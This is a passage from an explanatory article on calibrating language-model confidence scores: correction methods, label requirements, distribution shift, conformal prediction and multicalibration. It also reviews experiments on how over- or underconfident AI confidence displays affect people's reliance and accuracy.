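Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected one. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines it as the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the labelled answers. The fitting procedure sorts the answers by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as the score rises. Suppose 50 answers at each of the scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 turn out to be 60%, 80% and 70% correct. Accuracy falls between 0.8 and 0.9, so those two groups merge and both scores become 0.75, while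 0.7 becomes 0.60. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, the method amounts to sorting scores into bins with boundaries fitted to the data.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers, and neither does Platt scaling when $a$ is positive, so both leave the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties, but none of the three methods can make a score better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

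Ma and colleagues applied these corrections to their mathematical word problems. On GSMHard, the answer-token score of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.622. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.091 and isotonic regression to 0.064. For Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.062 to 0.019. The raw ECE equalled the share of wrong answers, so nearly all the scores must have been close to 1. A correction can lower them all to about 94%, which matches the model's accuracy but doesn't help identify which answers to check.

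### How many answers to label

The number of labels depends on how precisely we want to know the accuracy in each score range. Solving the pollster's margin-of-error formula for the number of answers gives, for an accuracy $p$ and a margin $d$,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

| True accuracy in the range | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 380 | 1,070 | 2,400 |
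| 80% | 250 | 680 | 1,540 |
| 95% | 70 | 200 | 460 |

For an app that shows five levels of confidence, the developer needs roughly 1,000 to 2,000 labelled answers to estimate the accuracy of each level to within 5 percentage points. If only 5% of answers fall in one level's score range, a random sample would need 5,000 answers to include 250 from it. The developer can label fewer by oversampling that range. Choosing answers by their score doesn't bias the measured accuracy at that score, as long as the choice within each range is random.

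Fitting a curve takes fewer labels, because each answer also helps to estimate the accuracy at nearby scores. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, 50 labelled problems reduced the ECE substantially, and the harder dataset, GSMHard, needed fewer labels than the easier ones. Detecting overconfidence requires errors, and a random 50 problems contain about nine on GSM8K, where Llama got 82% right, compared with 32 or 33 on GSMHard. Samples this small are enough to find a rough correction, but not to confirm that the corrected score is accurate to within a few points.

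### When fewer answers are right

Suppose the developer has recalibrated the scores so that answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and the model gets 80% of all questions right. The bank then offers the app to business customers, whose questions are harder, and the model gets only 40% of them right. For these customers, a score of 0.9 may no longer mean a 90% chance of being right.

We can work out how often answers with a score of 0.9 are now right if we assume that scores are distributed as before within both the right and the wrong answers. Of 1,000 original answers, 800 were right and 200 wrong. Suppose 90 of the right answers (11.25%) and 10 of the wrong ones (5%) had a score of 0.9. Among 1,000 answers to business customers, 400 are right and 600 wrong, so we expect 45 right answers and 30 wrong ones at 0.9. Answers with that score are now right 45 times out of 75, or 60% of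 the time.

In general, if the overall accuracy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the odds for a calibrated score $s$ become

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the example, the new odds are 9 × (2/3)/4 = 1.5, a probability of 0.6. Similarly, 0.99 becomes 0.94, 0.8 becomes 0.4 and 0.5 becomes 0.14. The model and the AUROC haven't changed, but the old percentages are now wrong by up to about 40 points.

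Statisticians call this kind of change label shift. Under label shift, the developer can estimate the new accuracy without any new labels by starting with a guess for $\pi'$, converting the scores, using their average as the next guess, and repeating until the average stops changing. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested this method on eight small open models that graded text by stating the probability that a given answer was correct. The researchers moved corrections between eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, summarization and code, in 448 combinations. The method lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 when they artificially created a pure label shift, but when they moved corrections between real tasks, the results were worse than the raw scores in 49% of cases. Real tasks differ in more than the share of right answers. The 0.6 in the example assumes that only this share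 changes, so the developer would still have to check it.

### Confidence that barely follows difficulty

A model could avoid the problem by giving lower scores to harder questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested how well eleven models from 2024 and 2025 do this. The results are mainly about stated confidence. The models reasoned briefly, gave an answer, and wrote down a probability that it was right. Across six sets of questions, their stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

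The average hides large differences between sets. Here are GPT-4o's results on four of them:

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 97% | 92% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 93% | 79% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 85% | 93% |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 36% | 86% |

GPT-4o was underconfident on the two easy sets, as were nearly all the models, and overconfident on the others. A correction fitted to the reading questions would raise its scores, but its scores on the logic puzzles need to be lowered. The headline figure of 9 points of overconfidence therefore depends on this mix of questions, and another mix could have made the same models appear underconfident overall.

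To vary only difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which an American would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official life tables supplied the correct probability. For the 1-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the correct figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, when it was 92.0%. Their confidence therefore rose by 46 points while the correct probability rose by 82. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, that confidence will change less than accuracy does if it is a noisy signal of accuracy.

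The five reasoning models did much better on this task. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Recall may explain some of this difference. An automated judge found strong evidence that about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used specific figures from the life tables.

The paper reports token-probability results for only three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. Their token scores tended to be higher than their stated scores, and the ECE was similar, though usually slightly worse. Michael and colleagues point out that the comparison is flawed because the models had reasoned before answering, which distorts the probability of the answer token, as with the mathematical word problems. So the 88% and 79% shouldn't be quoted as evidence about token probabilities.

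The calibration of more recent models also varies by type of question. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models to state their confidence on 200 private questions of four types. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could know the answer to, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models mostly stated 25% on those questions, which is the chance of guessing right among four options, but they were right more often than that. With 50 questions of each type, small gaps could easily be due to chance, but the difference between severe overconfidence on some types and underconfidence on another within one model is unlikely to be.

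### Weighting old questions to resemble new ones

If the new questions are a different mix of familiar kinds, the developer may be able to reuse the old labels by counting some of them more than others, as pollsters do with an unbalanced sample. Recall the 500 answers with a score of 0.95, of which 300 were about geography (95% right) and 200 about tax law (67.5% right). Suppose that in a new app, 20% of the answers with this score are about geography and 80% about tax law. Each old geography answer then counts 0.2/0.6, or a third, and each tax answer counts 0.8/0.4, or 2. The weighted accuracy is

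$$\frac{285 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 135 \times 2}{300 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 200 \times 2} = \frac{365}{500} = 0.73$$

In general, the weight of a question $x$ is the ratio of the two question distributions, $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$. For any loss $\ell$, such as the Brier score,

$$E_{\text{new}}[\ell] = E_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,\ell\,]$$

A correction that minimises the weighted loss on old questions therefore minimises the ordinary loss on new ones, if the chance of a right answer to any given question is the same in both settings and every kind of question in the new app also occurs among the old ones. If the new app includes questions about inheritance law and the old one had none, the ratio for those questions is infinite and there are no labelled examples to weight.

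Developers can't list the probability of every possible question, so they estimate how many times as likely a question is among the new questions as among the old. They can do this by training a classifier on equal numbers of old questions and unlabelled new ones to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a question a probability $c$ of being new, the question's weight is $c/(1-c)$, so a question that looks 80% likely to be new counts four times.

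In the tests with grading models, weighting worked only where the researchers had built in an overlap between old and new questions. There, it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as well as weighting with the true ratio did. Between real tasks, the classifier could nearly always tell old questions from new ones perfectly, which means there were no old questions resembling the new ones to give more weight to. The researchers had capped extreme weights, which left the weights almost equal, and the Brier score was 0.362 with or without weighting.

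A more sophisticated method would still need labels or assumptions. Suppose all the new answers look alike and have the same score. They might be right 25% of the time or 75% of the time, and the unlabelled data would be identical in both cases. Any estimate of their accuracy would therefore be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

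Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

Suppose a model answers 99 labelled multiple-choice questions, and we record the probability it gave to the right option in each. If the tenth lowest of these is 0.15, the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the four options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, the set contains the first two. This works because the new question comes from the same source as the other 99. The probability of its right option is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 10% chance that it is among the ten lowest and the set leaves out the right option. The guarantee also holds for a poor model, but its sets are larger.

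The argument requires only that the labelled questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one pool. It requires no knowledge of the model or its training text. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if there is a shift between the labelled questions and the new ones. Weighted versions of the argument depend on the same ratio $w(x)$ as before.

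Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all questions. Suppose half the questions get a set with a single option, which is right 85% of the time, and the other half get a larger set, which contains the right option 95% of the time. The guarantee holds because the average is 90%, but someone who reads a single option as "90% sure" is overconfident.

A related method, conformal risk control, aims to limit a system's errors by having it answer only when its confidence is above a set threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested what happens when the threshold comes from another dataset. A Llama model answered 28.8% of the questions in a science test when the threshold came from a harder multiple-choice exam, compared with 69.5% when it came from the science test itself. When the threshold came from one set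 of trivia questions and the test questions from another, the system answered nothing, even after the researchers added labelled examples from the second set. The transferred thresholds made the system less useful, because it did not answer many questions that it could have answered.

After some changes in the questions, no threshold or correction can make the confidence scores useful. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), a large jump in the difficulty of biomedical questions lowered the scores' AUROC to about 0.5, which means they separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. The only accurate correction would then assign nearly the same confidence to every answer.

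### Corrections on new subjects and languages

Ma and colleagues fitted corrections on one dataset or model and applied them unchanged to another. For Llama 3.1 8B, a correction fitted on the easier GSM8K with isotonic regression reduced the ECE on GSMHard by 0.21, far less than a correction fitted on GSMHard itself. Applying the GSMHard correction to GSM8K raised the ECE by 0.19, because that correction lowers the model's confidence to suit problems it mostly gets wrong.

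A correction fitted to one model can make another model's confidence scores much less accurate. Temperature scaling fitted to Qwen3 4B raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K from 0.17 to 0.82. Since 82% of Llama's answers were right, the corrected scores must have been close to zero. The fitted temperature was 3.9 for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama, so Qwen's setting apparently spread most of Llama's probability over irrelevant tokens. A developer who replaces the model behind an app should discard the old correction.

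*Binary Agreement* reports a similar problem with one of its calibrators, which used token probabilities. The calibrator had a low ECE on questions like those used to fit it, but when it was fitted on one mathematics dataset and applied to another, it did worse than the raw token probabilities.

A few labels from the new task help more than a correction fitted on another task. With the grading models, Platt scaling fitted on another task made the Brier score worse than no correction in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling did so in 13% of cases when fitted on another task, and in 9% when fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task. The drop from 34% to 9% therefore comes partly from the simpler method and partly from the new labels. Four stronger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had better raw scores, so a poor correction could do more damage. For them, Platt scaling fitted on another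 task made the scores worse in 55% of cases, while fitting to 16 new labels still helped on average. None of these corrections made the scores fit for display. With 16 new labels the ECE was still 0.25, although some of that is noise because each test used only 24 answers.

Calibration varies by language as it does by subject. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the token probabilities of eight families of open models on multiple-choice questions. Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language tested. A single isotonic correction for all languages reduced its average ECE from 0.24 to 0.09. Separate corrections for each language reduced it to 0.03, but this version also used probabilities from earlier layers of the network, so the separate corrections don't account for the whole improvement. Earlier research summarised in *Who Pays for Efficient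 Inference?* (2026) likewise found that labelled examples from several languages reduce the errors outside English, but only partly.

Calibration also depends on the format of the question. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the option letter had a mean ECE of 0.11, the best of the scores they tried. When they removed the options from the prompt for some of the post-trained models and averaged the token probabilities of the free-form answer instead, the ECE was 0.54. A developer who tests with multiple choice because it is easy to mark may learn little about an app that answers typed questions in sentences.

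### Errors that cancel out

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out even in a fresh random sample from the right app. Fedorova and colleagues found a case within a single topic and a single range of scores. Among Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions about computer security, those with corrected confidence scores between 70% and 80% had a mean score of 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were right, which is close to the mean score. But only 50.0% were right when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it hadn't. The groups are small (the second has 53 answers, and the percentages imply about 34 in the first), but a gap of 40 points is too large to be explained by sample size alone.

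The remedy is multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within each of a list of groups, which may overlap. At each step, the algorithm finds the combination of group and score where replacing the score with the observed accuracy would improve the Brier score most, and makes that replacement. It repeats this until no large gaps between score and accuracy remain. For the answers about geography and tax law, the first step would change the tax law score to 0.675 and leave geography at 0.95.

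On MMLU, a single correction for all answers gave a Brier score of 0.137. Correcting by topic lowered it to 0.127, and correcting by both topic and features of the reasoning lowered it to 0.112. Developers can't make this last correction if the provider hides the reasoning.

More groups also require more labels. With 20 topics, five score ranges and 250 labels for each combination, the developer needs 25,000 labelled answers. The list of groups is never complete, since any group can contain smaller groups nobody has thought of. If tests show that a score is calibrated for tax questions in German, the developer can say so, but can't say that it is calibrated for every kind of question a user might ask.

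### Does anyone need to know the training data?

Measuring whether a score holds takes only scores and correctness judgements, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. It doesn't require the knowledge of the training data that the Hacker News commenter asked for. None of the formulas above includes the training distribution, and the ratio used in weighting compares two distributions of questions to the app. If 250 randomly chosen answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time, the score works for those questions, even if the model's developer keeps all its training text secret.

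Access to the training text isn't enough either, because post-training and the prompt also change the scores. OLMo 3, whose training text is public, had the highest ECE in English (0.29) of the eight models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

Even a rough idea of a model's training text can help predict where its confidence scores will be informative. Zhou and colleagues compared LLaMA3's results in 122 languages with each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text that they used in place of Meta's unpublished training data. That share had a correlation of 0.66 with AUROC. Question difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain the differences between languages, since Terranova and colleagues found that language still mattered after they took accuracy into account.

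The size of the language gap is less certain. Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 0.05 for LLaMA3 in English and an average of 0.23 in 14 other languages, but some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the Brier scores beside them. In Chinese, 23% of the answers were right and the AUROC was 0.51, so the confidence scores were practically useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The ECE of 0.42 would then imply a Brier score of about 0.35, but the paper gives 0.20. The AUROC results, 0.80 in English and 0.64 elsewhere, don't have this problem. They also show that the prediction is rough, since Chinese had the lowest AUROC of all 15 languages, below Swahili and Yoruba, which have far less text on the web.

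Knowing what a model was trained on can also show that a test is misleading. If the model saw a public benchmark's questions during training, its scores may look well calibrated on that benchmark but be poorly calibrated on other questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept their questions private for this reason. This precaution is unnecessary for a random sample of users' own questions, because any questions the model has already seen are as common in the sample as they are in the app.

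A calibration measurement can become outdated. The provider may update the model, new customers may arrive, or a new tax law may make last year's right answers wrong. Watching the scores won't necessarily reveal this. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives an extreme case with only two scores, 0.25 and 0.75, each assigned to half of the answers. At first both are calibrated. Then the answers scored 0.25 become right 75% of the time and those scored 0.75 become right 25% of the time. The scores and the overall accuracy of 50% haven't changed, but every score is now wrong by 50 points. The developer therefore has to keep labelling new answers and comparing them with their scores. With 100 labels a month at a score of 0.8, the margin of error is about 8 points, so a fall in accuracy to 60% would be obvious within a month, while a fall to 75% could go unnoticed for much longer.

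Rare topics are a harder problem. If one question in a thousand is about inheritance across borders, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The developer can search the records for such questions and label them separately, but an app with 10,000 questions a month receives only about ten of them, so collecting 250 would take two years. Ten right answers out of ten are still compatible with an accuracy of 74%. Until there are enough labels, the developer can only show a percentage for this topic by assuming that the model does as well on it as on more common topics. Evidence about the training text is most useful here. If the relevant facts hardly appear in it, and the model can't work them out from others, the developer has a good reason to reject that assumption and show no percentage.

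## What an uncalibrated confidence number does to the people who see it

People act on a confidence score even when it doesn't match the accuracy of the answers, and few notice the mismatch. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* with 126 people who had to decide whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each participant chose a city, saw an AI's choice and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was a script that was right 70% of the time, and its confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80% in three groups of 42 people.

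All three groups became more accurate with the AI's help. The gain was 11.9 percentage points when the average confidence matched the AI's accuracy, 6.5 when it was ten points too low and 7.2 when it was ten points too high. People working alone got about 65% of such photos right, so the group with the matching percentages reached roughly 77%, higher than people or the AI alone. People who saw the inflated percentages accepted more wrong advice, and people who saw the low ones rejected more correct advice.

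Li and colleagues gave participants ten practice photos without feedback, then asked them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one answered correctly, slightly less than the one in three expected from random guessing.

"Well calibrated" here means only that the average confidence matched the AI's accuracy, and individual percentages varied by up to 15 points around that average. Shifting the percentages by ten points in either direction still made participants lose about two fifths of the benefit of the AI's advice.

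### Telling people that the score is wrong

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 126 people, telling them at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants learned whether their final choice was right after each of the ten practice photos, and how accurate the AI had been at the end of the practice. They then judged 30 photos without feedback, as in the first experiment.

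| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no warning | Accuracy gain, no warning | Advice adopted, warning and feedback | Accuracy gain, warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its good advice, so their accuracy gain hardly changed.

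In principle, they could have subtracted ten points from every percentage and done as well as the people with the calibrated AI. Instead, they came to distrust the AI's predictions, which were as good as before. The warning may have contributed, because its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who learned that their AI was underconfident accepted barely more of its advice, even though they had good reason to accept more.

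General warnings seem to have a similar effect. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 500 people, messages about the risks of language models lowered participants' trust in the models for health questions but did not make participants more confident in deciding when to rely on one. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without gaining that confidence.

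### Confident labels on wrong answers

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The study gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. The AI was again a script, and it was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right on about 26%.

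Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the AI's confidence matched the correctness of its answer, but by only 2 points where it did not. When the AI was right but its confidence was labeled "low", participants mostly kept their own wrong answers.

These figures measure discrimination at least as much as calibration. Fregosi and colleagues called an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, although a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. If "high" means 80% and 80% of the answers with that label are right, this method would still class the other 20% as miscalibrated.

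On the eight "calibrated" puzzles, the confidence labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1). On the seven "miscalibrated" ones, every wrong answer had a higher label than every right one (an AUROC of 0). The AI's confidence was medium on the other five. A real model's scores lie between these extremes, so the 18-point difference is closer to an upper limit than to the effect of ordinary overconfidence. The two sets also contained different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences in difficulty may have affected the result.

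Participants also rated how useful each piece of advice was, from 1 to 4. Advice with high confidence averaged 2.48, and advice with low confidence averaged 1.87. Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A developer who relies on user ratings therefore has an incentive to display high confidence even when it isn't justified.

### More confidence than accuracy

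The AI in both of these studies was scripted. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) used real answers from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1. The analysis covered 1,161 people, who each answered ten yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning and said how likely they were to be right. They could then revise both the answer and the probability. Some saw nothing new before revising, some saw a model's answer, and some saw the answer with the model's stated confidence.

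| Shown before revising | Accuracy before and after | Own confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% |
| Model's answer and stated confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% |

Seeing the model's answer helped people get more questions right, but it raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Showing the model's confidence as well did not significantly improve accuracy, but it increased overconfidence to 14.6 points, compared with 8.7 for people who saw only the answer.

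This shift can change whether someone acts on an answer. Suppose a person acts only when they are at least 80% sure. Given the averages in the last row of the table, they would have held back at first (68.5% sure) and gone ahead after seeing the model's confidence (84.5% sure), even though such answers were right only 70% of the time.

The percentages were misleading because the models' stated confidence was high almost regardless of the question. According to the line that Sun and colleagues fitted to 10,000 questions, GPT-4o was right only about 41% of the time when its stated confidence was 85%. At that accuracy, a user would do better to choose the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question, yet 85% sounds reassuring. When stated confidence was between 80% and 90%, participants' accuracy did not improve, while their overconfidence rose by 16 points compared with people who saw nothing new.

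These were stated percentages, and token scores might have ranked the answers better. But a user can't tell from the screen how an app computed its "85%", so an equally inaccurate token score would probably have a similar effect.

Even a well-calibrated score can affect how sure people are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, a task much like the census task Cruz and colleagues gave to language models. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

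Participants' confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and part of this change remained when they later worked without it. They were right only 64% of the time without help, so a confidence near 80%, which suits the AI, is too high for them. The shift was modest, and smaller still among participants who learned after each case whether they had been right.

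### Why users can't easily correct the number

Most people who see "80%" beside an answer will assume that such answers are right 80% of the time, which is true only if the score is calibrated. To find out that it isn't, a user has to learn how often answers with that score are right.

Checking whether a confidence score is accurate takes more outcomes than most users ever see. A model that is right 70% of the time will get at least eight answers right in 38% of samples of ten, which is consistent with a score of 80%. By the standard margin-of-error formula, a user would have to check about 80 answers with similar scores, on the same kind of question, to know the accuracy to within ten percentage points.

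Users also decide which answers to check based on the score. Of the 1,000 answers in the example at the beginning, 500 have a score of 0.95, and 80 of those are wrong. A user who trusts the score will check the answers at 0.55 and 0.75 and accept the rest. They will find many errors where the score led them to expect some, but none of the 80 at 0.95, so their experience will seem to confirm that the score works.

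People can learn to correct for a bad score if they get enough feedback. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested 200 people on whether they could judge if an AI was right about which of two colours had more dots in a brief animation. The two colours had the same number of dots, so participants could rely only on the AI's confidence. They found out immediately after each of 50 trials whether their judgement was correct. With an overconfident AI, they judged 55% of its answers correctly in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% at first to 19% by the end.

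Learning was hardest for a group whose AI was right more often when its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never learned the pattern well. People start by assuming that higher confidence means a better answer, and some keep assuming it even when every trial contradicts it. Li and Steyvers also estimate that participants began with too much trust, treating an answer marked 50% as about 65% likely to be right.

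This is good evidence that miscalibration doesn't have to mislead people forever, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The overconfident AI's confidence was typically 88% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones, with little overlap. The AUROC was almost 1, far above the 0.87 that GPT-4o's token score reached on the medical exam. Li and Steyvers point out that learning would probably be harder with late feedback or none. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a contract clause may never find out whether the answer was right.

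### What people conclude from the text alone

Hiding the score does not solve the problem, because people still judge the answer, and do so badly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants never saw the model's token score, which was the probability of the chosen letter on multiple-choice questions and P(True) on short-answer ones.

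With ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this, because the researchers spread them evenly over the range of token scores and so included more doubtful answers than a typical user would see. But participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the token scores for the same answers reached 0.75 to 0.78. The token scores therefore contained useful information that readers couldn't get from the text.

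Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell which were right. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the reply contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the token score. They had collected ratings of explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the score. In those ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

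Their own answers did not improve, however. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps people only if they have a better one. The people with the city photos had useful knowledge of their own, which probably explains why a good score helped them so much.

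### Using an imperfect score to decide what to check

An uncalibrated score is most useful for choosing which answers to check. Suppose a user has time to check half of the 1,000 answers. The 500 answers with the lowest scores contain 195 of the 275 errors, whereas a random 500 would contain about 138. Only the order of the scores matters here, so the user doesn't need to see a percentage. The app can put the lowest-scoring answers at the top of a list or mark them "check this".

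It is less certain whether people do check the right things. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. Another saw actual token probabilities, shown as a red background on low-probability words that darkened as the probability fell. The remaining groups saw either one stated score for the whole answer or a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

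No display made people more accurate. The group without confidence information got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%, but the differences were not significant. The red highlighting increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and there was no sign that agreement rose only when the model was right. One possible reason is that most words in a fluent answer have a high probability, so a wrong answer can show almost no sign of doubt.

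People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps also searched the web less often, on 25% of questions compared with 34% for those who saw no scores, and clicked fewer links. They seem to have used the scores instead of checking the facts. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for finding uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume someone has verified the text without highlights. In the example of the 1,000 answers, 16% of the unmarked half would be wrong.

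A developer can still use an unvalidated score internally to choose which answers trained staff review. Staff can follow a fixed rule about which answers to check, and they see enough outcomes to notice when the rule fails. The experiments give little reason to show ordinary users the raw percentage, because it raises their confidence more reliably than it improves their accuracy.

### Words, ranges, refusals and sources

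People also act on words such as "probably", which avoid false precision but can be as miscalibrated as a number. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty while answering exam questions in five languages. About 15% of the answers with strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", were wrong (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin).

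A hedge such as "I think" may also not prompt the same caution when translated. Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. They also cite earlier research which found that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones, so leaving out such words also affects how much people rely on an answer.

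A range such as "75–85%" is misleading unless it is based on checked answers. Adding plus or minus five points to a raw token probability would only introduce a second unfounded number.

An app can also decline to answer when the score is low, so users don't have to interpret it. If it withheld the 200 answers with a score of 0.55, the accuracy of the answers shown would rise from 72.5% to 76.9%. But users would miss 110 correct answers, and they would still see the 80 errors with a score of 0.95.

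Sources may help more with errors of that kind, because a user can check them however confident the model is. According to a review of earlier research in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), both sources and visible inconsistencies in an explanation reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Confidence scores brought trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not improve decisions, because users couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

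Showing people sources doesn't always change what they do, though. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they relied on its answers about as much. Several were short of time and edited the model's text very little, so they may have seen the weak points without acting on them.
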